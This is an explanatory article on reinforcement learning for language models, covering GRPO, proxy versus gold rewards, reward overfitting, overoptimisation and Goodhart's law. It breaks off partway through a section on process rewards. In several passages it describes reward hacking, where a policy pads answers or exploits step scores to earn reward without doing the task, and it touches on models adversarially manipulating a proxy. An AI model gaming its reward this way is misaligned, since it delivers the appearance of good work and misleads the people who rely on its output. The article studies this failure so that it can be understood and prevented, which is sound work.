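# Reward overfitting and late decline in reinforcement learning for language models

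## How reinforcement learning trains a language model and what is measured along the way

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its actions numerical scores and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate worked examples. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

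Trainers nearly always use a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what they want, because nobody can write down a formula for something like a good medical answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise that raising the expected value of a good proxy should also raise the expected true reward. This often works, but it can hold for the first few hundred updates and then fail, so that quality rises, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising or stays flat.

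### One update, from prompt to new weights

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A widely used recipe for training it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy. Each sampled response is a rollout.
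3. Score every rollout.
4. Compare each score with the others in its group, which gives the rollout an "advantage".
5. Change the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.
6. From time to time, save a copy of the weights, a checkpoint.

An update step is one change to the model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 responses (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). During the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The software sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so most updates used responses that the policy had generated several updates earlier. GRPO accounts for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy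 to its probability under the policy that generated it, and it clips that ratio to limit how much any single batch can change the policy.

The comparison in step 4 is simple arithmetic. If r is a rollout's score, its advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts for that one prompt. Take four answers to a maths problem, of which only the first is right, with scores 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 and three times −0.25. Their squares average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. Dividing gives advantages of 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. With three right answers and one wrong, the signs flip: 0.58 each for the right ones, −1.73 for the mistake. A rare success therefore gets a much harder push than a common one.

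Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the grader is a language model marking essays, and it gives 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. The advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, so a difference of 0.02, which may be noise or a preference for bullet points, now changes the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and three wrong ones. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on locating findings in medical images, adds it under the square root, but this reduces the effect only if the constant is large relative to the variance of the scores. If all four scores are equal, all four advantages are zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the prompt then provides no reward signal.

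### Where the score comes from

A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons or labels to score responses. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model picked the better response in each pair. For safety, DeepSeek trained another on 106,000 responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A reward model can score any response, but its scores are less reliable for responses quite unlike those it learned from.

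A verifier automatically checks a model's output, either by comparing a final answer with the known one or by compiling a program and running it against test cases. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek used verifiers for maths, code and logic. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. Verifiers are harder to exploit, but a bad argument that reaches the right number still passes an answer check.

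For questions without a checkable answer, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model grade each response against a checklist written for the prompt. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write it as

R = Σ(w × s) / Σw

where w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 if the judge ticks it and 0 if not. A response that meets criteria of weight 5 and 3 but misses one of weight 2 earns 0.8. How far to trust the ticks depends heavily on the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular choice, agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both.

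The word "stepwise" is ambiguous because "step" can mean an update of the weights or a part of a response, such as one line of a proof. Every run proceeds by update steps, but only some runs reward reasoning steps. An outcome reward scores only the final result, and GRPO then gives every token (word or word fragment) in the response the same advantage. A process reward scores each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* also describes this variant of GRPO, which normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 update steps without scores for individual reasoning steps. The distinction between the two rewards is less clear in theory, since Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to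 training with a process reward that the group comparisons supply implicitly.

### What a run can plot

The training reward is the average proxy reward of each batch. The training loop already computes it, so tracking it requires no extra computation, and nearly every team does so.

Running the same grader on prompts kept out of training gives a second curve, which shows whether the policy's gains carry over to new prompts. In *PIPer* (2025), which trained models to write software set-up scripts, both curves rose and then slowed, with only a small gap between them. However, because both sets were scored by the same grader, one that overrated padded answers would have done so on both.

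A gold score comes from a better and more expensive grader, and the policy is not trained to raise it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and scored the policy with both the large model and the smaller ones. Later work uses stronger language models as the gold grader. Yang and colleagues ran a gold judge every 20 update steps, but could not have afforded to use it in the training loop, where it would have cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

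A gold score is still only a grader's judgment, so it can be biased. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias shifts the whole gold curve up or down but cannot make it fall while the proxy curve rises. This is a good reason to compare the directions of the two curves and ignore the size of the gap between them. The argument does not cover a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes, as Yang and colleagues concede.

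The last curve measures movement, not quality. KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of

log(probability now / probability under the starting model)

If the starting model answered "yes" to some question half the time and the trained one answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A divergence of zero means no change. Trainers often limit the divergence by subtracting a small multiple of it from the objective. Gao and colleagues found that without such a limit, it grew roughly with the square of the number of update steps. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers also monitor it because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

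KL divergence is a poor measure of how much training has harmed a policy. Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can drift without affecting the proxy or gold score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL also depends on the reference model. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty in that run measured drift since the last replacement rather than total drift from the starting model.

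Here are the four curves at five checkpoints of an invented run:

| Checkpoint | Update step | Training reward | Same reward, unseen prompts | Gold score | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 16 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 25 |

Someone who saw only the training reward would think the run was healthy and levelling off, and would keep checkpoint 5. Results on the unseen prompts would lead to the same choice. But the gold score peaked at checkpoint 3 and then fell by 0.09. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would also miss this decline, because the gold score still rose overall, from 0.48 to 0.52.

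### Four ways to get worse

People describe quite different faults with the words "it overfitted" or "it got worse", and the remedies differ.

Reward overfitting occurs when the reward model fits its training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones, and it can happen before the policy has changed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give a toy case with three possible responses, of which the first is best. The data compare the first with the second a thousand times, but the first with the third only once. Because human choices are noisy, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores the third response infinitely higher than the first. In practice, the reward model's error on held-out comparisons starts to rise, sometimes after a single pass through the data. None of the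 columns in the invented table would show this rise directly.

Policy overfitting occurs when the policy earns more on its training prompts than on unseen ones under the same reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on validation problems stayed near 72%. Because the two problem sets differ, the evidence of overfitting is that only the training rate rose, not the gap between the two rates. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, call much the same thing "implicit reward overfitting", though their rewards came from rules and they trained no reward model that could overfit. In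 the invented table, policy overfitting would leave the unseen-prompt column near 0.73 while the training reward continued rising to 0.80.

In overoptimisation, the policy generalises, but to the wrong target. The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold score begins to fall, as happens from checkpoint 3 onwards. Lambert distinguishes the two faults: overfitting is identified by comparing one metric on two sets of data, whereas in overoptimisation the metric itself was imperfect from the start. DeepSeek saw overoptimisation with its helpfulness reward model, when the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. Gao and colleagues measured the gold score's full rise and fall under controlled conditions. Reward hacking is a related but separate term for behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as opening every answer with a tidy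 summary because the rubric asks for good organisation. The gold score can still rise during some hacking if real improvement outpaces it.

Finally, a model can decline even if every reward it receives is correct. In the run by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on two harder maths benchmarks barely moved between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, the chance of finding at least one right answer in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, because the policy had narrowed to fewer ways of solving problems. *RLoop* (2025) similarly reports that policies kept solving new validation problems while losing the ability to solve others, until the losses caught up with the gains.

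The gold score can fall both in this last case and under overoptimisation. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to have the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same responses. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the training judge and the stronger panel identical prompts, responses and rubrics, so any gap in their grades had to come from the judges. If the stronger judge rejects responses that the training judge accepts, the reward is at fault. If the two agree but some other ability has still declined, the decline has another cause.

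The shape in the invented table is also only one possibility. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of many samples does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses that example to argue that an imperfect proxy does not have to produce any particular curve. True quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which responses the errors favour.

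## Why quality rises and then falls under a learned reward

A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still make a policy worse. The harm from each mistake depends on how often the current policy produces the responses involved. That frequency changes with every update, so training can improve the policy at first and later make it worse.

### The covariance rule

Take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Response i has probability p_i under the current policy, proxy score r_i and gold score g_i. Let R be the average proxy score, Σ p_i r_i, and G the average gold score, Σ p_i g_i. Suppose that training changes each probability in proportion to the response's advantage, here simply its proxy score minus the average:

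rate of change of p_i = p_i × (r_i − R)

In evolutionary game theory this is the replicator equation, which describes types that spread when they do better than average. The scores themselves are fixed, so the average gold score can change only through the probabilities. Its rate of change is

Σ g_i × p_i × (r_i − R) = Σ p_i r_i g_i − R × G

The right-hand side is the covariance of the proxy and gold scores over responses sampled from the current policy. It is positive when responses that score above average on the proxy also tend to score above average on gold. Quality rises while the covariance is positive, peaks when it crosses zero, and falls once it is negative. Replacing g_i with r_i gives the rate of change of the average proxy score, which is the variance of the proxy scores. Variance is never negative, so the average proxy score never falls, even while quality is falling.

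Here is a case with three responses and two policies:

| Response | Proxy score | Gold score | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and sound | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B: padded, mostly wrong | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| C: useless | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Under the early policy, R is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.21, and G is 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.215. The average of proxy times gold is 0.16 + 0.015 = 0.175. The covariance is 0.175 − 0.21 × 0.215 = 0.130, so quality is rising fast. Under the later policy, R is 0.87, G is 0.717 and the average product is 0.597. The covariance is 0.597 − 0.624 = −0.027, so quality is now falling. The variance of the proxy is 0.017, so the proxy is still rising.

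The reward model has not changed between the two columns. It misranks A and B and ranks the other two pairs correctly, both times. The difference is in how much each pair counts. Covariance is also a sum over pairs, where each pair contributes

p_i × p_j × (gap in proxy score) × (gap in gold score)

Early on, the comparison of A with C contributes 0.120, B with C contributes 0.011, and A with B contributes −0.001. Later, when C has nearly vanished, the same comparisons contribute 0.005, 0.001 and −0.033. The largest effect now comes from comparing A with B, which the reward model gets wrong.

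The later policy in that table has round numbers and does not lie exactly on the path that starts from the early one. Under the replicator equation, each response's probability at time t is proportional to its starting probability times exp(t × r_i), so the exact path is easy to compute:

| t | A | B | C | Average proxy | Average gold | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.210 | 0.215 | 0.130 |
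| 2 | 0.469 | 0.175 | 0.355 | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.326 | 0.089 | 0.794 | 0.683 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.389 | 0.039 | 0.846 | 0.689 | −0.009 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.649 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.546 | −0.032 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.348 | −0.009 |

The gold reward peaks at 0.690 just before t = 5. Between then and t = 20, it falls by half, while the proxy reward rises by only 0.14.

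Real training follows this rule only roughly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the replicator equation comes from natural gradient ascent, a method that adjusts each update for how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent gives something similar but not identical. It moves each response's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) at the rate p_i × (r_i − R), so common responses get an extra push. The gold score then changes at the rate

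Σ p_i² × (r_i − R) × (g_i − G)

which is 0.044 for the early policy in the example and −0.015 for the later one. The peak moves, but the rise and fall remain. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed on each prompt and leaves the sign alone.

The network itself causes a bigger departure because responses share weights. The equations in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* show that pushing up one response also pushes up others with similar internal features. Rewarding one padded answer makes other padded answers more likely, including on prompts where the reward model would have scored them low. A real run also averages over thousands of prompts, some past their peak quality and some still short of it.

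The same identity is part of the Price equation in population genetics. *The Price equation program* (2018) explains that the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance of that trait with fitness, provided individuals pass the trait on unchanged. If the proxy is treated as fitness, the trait can be gold score, answer length or any other measurable property of a response. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Engineers can estimate the covariance between gold score and proxy score during a run by scoring the same responses with both graders.

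The rule also covers training with a KL penalty. If trainers maximise the proxy minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each response its starting probability times exp(λ × r_i), rescaled to sum to one. This is the formula used for the second table, with λ in place of t. Loosening the penalty by raising λ therefore produces the same sequence of policies as training for longer. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the matching result that the proxy rises while true value stalls or falls wherever the proxy's variance is positive and its covariance with true value is zero or negative.

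A version of this result also holds for one large step. Some methods train a policy to imitate its own successful attempts, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the gain in true reward at each decision is the covariance of the true and proxy advantages divided by the average proxy value. If the proxy scores above are the probabilities that a grader accepts each response, the first round of imitation gains 0.130/0.21, or about 0.62, and raises the average gold score from 0.215 to 0.833. It also removes C, because the grader never accepts it. The second round lowers the average gold score to 0.803.

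### How a reward model comes to misrank responses

Reward overfitting is one way a reward model can score a pair like A and B wrongly. In a toy case from Zhu and colleagues, a single unlucky comparison gave a bad response an infinitely high score. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training reward models, which keeps falling as the model widens the score gap on a pair it already ranks the way the label does. When labelers have compared a pair a thousand times, the dissenting votes limit the gap, but a pair compared only once has no dissenting votes.

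More data fixes this if the mix of comparisons stays fixed, because the fitted scores then converge to the true ones. But in real datasets, some responses appear in only one or two comparisons, however large the dataset is. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model does arbitrarily badly on new comparisons.

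Their analysis also explains why practitioners usually stop training a reward model after one pass through the data. After a single gradient step from equal scores, the responses' scores differ in proportion to their net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost). In the toy case, the best response wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second response and loses its one comparison with the third, for a net 461. The third response has a net 1. The best response is well ahead because a single comparison cannot produce a high score in one step, though it can over further passes.

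Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy in the same paper, replaces every label after each training pass with a weighted mix of the old label and the reward model's predicted probability. When a pair has many comparisons, the scores get close to their true values before the labels have changed much. When it has few, the label moves towards 50:50 first, and the two scores stay close together.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as gold. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while smoothing avoided this. They then took the checkpoint of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The policy trained against the standard reward model still overoptimised within a few thousand steps, so stopping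 a reward model before it overfits does not prevent the later fall in quality. With the smoothed reward model, the gold score kept rising for as long as they trained, which is encouraging, although the models were very small. They concede that their method deals with random errors in the preference data, and that systematic bias may also contribute to the decline.

### Measuring the rise and fall

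Later work builds on measurements by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes the distribution of answers a user sees without changing any weights. They calculate its KL divergence from the starting model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

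In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)
- best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Broadly, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the improvement wears off. Since KL grew roughly with the square of the number of update steps, d grew roughly in line with the steps and can serve as a crude clock.

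To find the peak for reinforcement learning, differentiate the first formula with respect to d, which gives a − b × ln d − b. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gain there is b × d. Take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The peak comes at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. By d = exp(2.5) = 12.2 the policy is back where it started. If b were 0.3 instead, the peak would move to d = 10.3, or 106 nats. Because b sits inside an exponential, a modest error in estimating it early in a run can put the predicted peak in quite the wrong place.

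The best-of-n formula is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where it still held. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that extrapolated best. It implies an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

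Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so the peak was higher and came later. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

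Policy size had little effect on overfitting, though only two sizes were compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Many practitioners rely on the KL penalty, but it affected quality about as much as stopping the run earlier would have. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model. At any given KL divergence, however, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

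KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

These curves are all averages, and the smooth rise and fall appears only across many questions. On one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on gold. The gold model scored the pothole definition above "A sponge", and the experiment does not measure any mismatch between gold scores and what people want.

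The formula also suggests that refreshing the reward model would help. If trainers stop k times at equal intervals of d to collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, and a and b stay the same in every round, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the worked example, four rounds would add about 2.5 to the gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues deduced this but did not test it.

### Goodhart's law, and why noise is not enough

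Many writers call this behaviour an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several mechanisms, only some of which can make quality fall. Gao and colleagues use a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that lists four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error that is independent of quality. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so quality still improves.

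The covariance rule gives the same answer. The covariance of (gold + noise) with gold is the variance of gold plus the covariance of noise with gold. Gold and noise start out independent, so the second term is zero. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × gold) × exp(t × noise). Because one factor depends only on gold and the other only on noise, the two remain independent throughout training. The covariance therefore stays equal to the variance of gold, which cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues derive their version differently, assuming normally distributed gold scores and noise that is either normal or small. Their gold curves did fall, so they conclude that either the noise breaks those assumptions or something else caused the decline.

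This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues, who get a collapse from noisy votes alone. In their example, the error is infinite for one response and tiny for the others. With only three responses, an error that uneven cannot be independent of quality, and there are no other responses to average it out.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and quality weakens. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. On this reading, b measures how inaccurately the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, which fits the finding that b shrinks as reward models get larger.

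Length can also mislead in a causal way, because informative answers tend to be long but making an answer longer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to behave much like noise in their data. The last kind is adversarial, where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak for that and cautioned that their scaling laws might break down once models were capable of it. Their curves therefore need to be checked before they are applied to today's models.

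They also note that ordinary overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law, where the measure is the score on a finite set of examples and the goal is performance on new ones.

### How general is the curve?

Rubric rewards produce the same rise and fall, and so do methods with no separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, fits the policy directly to human comparisons. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty so that the policy defines a reward equal to β × log(probability now / probability under the starting model), where β is a constant. Training raises this implicit reward for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy generates no responses during training, so training cannot reinforce answers that a reward model overrates.

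Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO also overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, where a smaller β lets the policy drift further. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

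The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the fall, so length does not fully explain it. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses had any visible relation to the win rate, so a trainer could not have used either to detect the decline.

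Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted their win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so their data support a rise and then a fall but do not show that the formula needs a logarithm. The decline may also have a different cause. They point to the loss function, which leaves the policy under-constrained, whereas the classical explanation is that the reward model is scoring samples unlike its training data.

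Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left untidy, which is how the amount of comparison data limits the gain. In their model the gold scores of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

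where K is the KL divergence that trainers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Two ideas lie behind this. The best of N normal draws sits about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and K nats of divergence allow roughly the equivalent of choosing among exp(K) draws. Meanwhile M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others.

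Improvement therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests that further optimisation stops helping once the policy has drifted past a KL divergence of about ln(pM). For 300,000 comparisons, that limit is at most 12.6 nats, and it is lower if p is small.

The bound levels off but does not turn down, so something else must cause the fall. Their proof indicates the cause by considering an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons collected. Under that proxy, a policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score, so raising one raises the other. A response with no comparisons would stay at the average score, however striking it looked. Real reward models extrapolate with more confidence than their data justify, which causes the fall. The smoothing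 of Zhu and colleagues makes scores more conservative, and trainers who use ensembles of reward models have a similar aim.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(ln M), so the two can't be distinguished at that size. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fit better than ln M. These results come from best-of-n and from reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. The researchers did not train any policies, and they name doing so as a next step.

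Other shapes are possible. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n and related ways of choosing among samples. For a softened version, which picks high-scoring samples more often but not always, they show that the best setting is where the covariance of true reward and proxy is zero, the same condition as for training. They call their central theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it states only that, as selection gets stricter, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

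Even the single turn needs a condition that the theorem omits. It holds if the gold score changes direction no more than once as the proxy score increases. For example, four responses could have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, gold scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1 : exp(−5) : exp(−20) : exp(−45). Under the replicator equation, each response in turn becomes the most common. The average gold score rises from 0.01 to 0.99 by t = 10, falls back to 0.01 by t = 20 and returns to 0.99 by t = 30. The example is contrived, but it shows that neither a decline nor a recovery in the gold curve has to be permanent.

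Khalaf and colleagues showed that even a small flaw in a proxy reward can make true reward decline under best-of-n sampling. In one experiment, their proxy matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Reversing it for only the top 5% caused true reward to decline as n grew. Tuning how strictly they selected responses raised true reward about 10% above ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. With trained proxies, true reward peaked and then fell in some runs, but when a proxy disagreed with the true reward from the beginning, the unmodified starting model was the best policy.

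### Errors that help

Disagreement between the proxy and gold rewards can also be harmless, and sometimes it speeds up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors by their effect on training, using the standard gradient rule in which each logit changes at the rate p_i × (r_i − R).

An error on a response that the starting policy almost never produces has almost no effect in a training run of limited length, because the factor p_i keeps the error's influence small. An error on a response whose proxy score is below the starting average is also usually harmless, because training makes that response less likely whether its score is 0.1 or 0.2. The exception is when that response is actually the best one.

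The surprising category concerns mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has gold score 1 and probability 0.01, a decent one has score 0.8 and probability 0.3, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.44, so the best response has an advantage of 1.44 and the decent one 1.24. Each logit grows in proportion to the response's advantage times its probability, so the decent response's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can concentrate on the decent response and stay there for a very long time, because gradients shrink as a policy becomes certain. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. A proxy that wrongly scored the decent response as bad would avoid this trap. The trap depends on the probability factor p_i in the logit update. Under the replicator equation, the best response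 would gain on the decent one from the first update.

This shows a limit of the covariance rule, which describes only the immediate change in quality. A proxy with a lower covariance at first may lead to a better policy in the end.

By the same reasoning, the policy may settle for a long time on a bad but common response with a middling proxy score, even though higher-scoring responses eventually replace it. The gold curve then plateaus where one might expect a peak.

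The usual test for choosing a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model puts the preferred response first. A modified version uses the classification to ignore misrankings that the theory marks as harmless. In experiments that trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, the modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than the standard one. However, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so even the modified accuracy is a weak guide to how training with a reward model will turn out.

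The theory works better on the practical question of whether to give partial credit. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on prompts with two formatting constraints, one often much easier for the model than the other. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the starting model already met one constraint far more often, partial credit could leave it stuck having learned only the easy one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed, so how often the starting model meets each constraint doesn't by itself determine which reward works better.

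## Rewards for each reasoning step or turn

Trainers often want to reward a response for the parts it gets right, as partial credit for a formatting constraint does on a small scale. A maths solution may run to 20 lines, and an agent (a model that acts through tools over many turns) may take 80 turns to produce one file. GRPO with an outcome reward pushes every token in a response in the same direction, so a sound derivation that ends in an arithmetic slip becomes less likely from start to finish, and a muddled one that reaches the right number becomes more likely.

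In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) name denser feedback as the main advantage of process rewards, because step scores show where a solution starts to fail. Some process reward models judge whether a step is correct in itself, so a true but useless remark scores well. Others estimate the chance that a solution will reach the right answer from that step.

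The survey finds that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at picking the best of several finished solutions. The case for them is weaker in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and policies can severely hack the step scores.

### From step scores to advantages

Trainers who score steps must decide how to combine the scores. One option is to average them into the response's reward before GRPO compares the responses in a group. Another is to give each step an advantage of its own:

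advantage of a step = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

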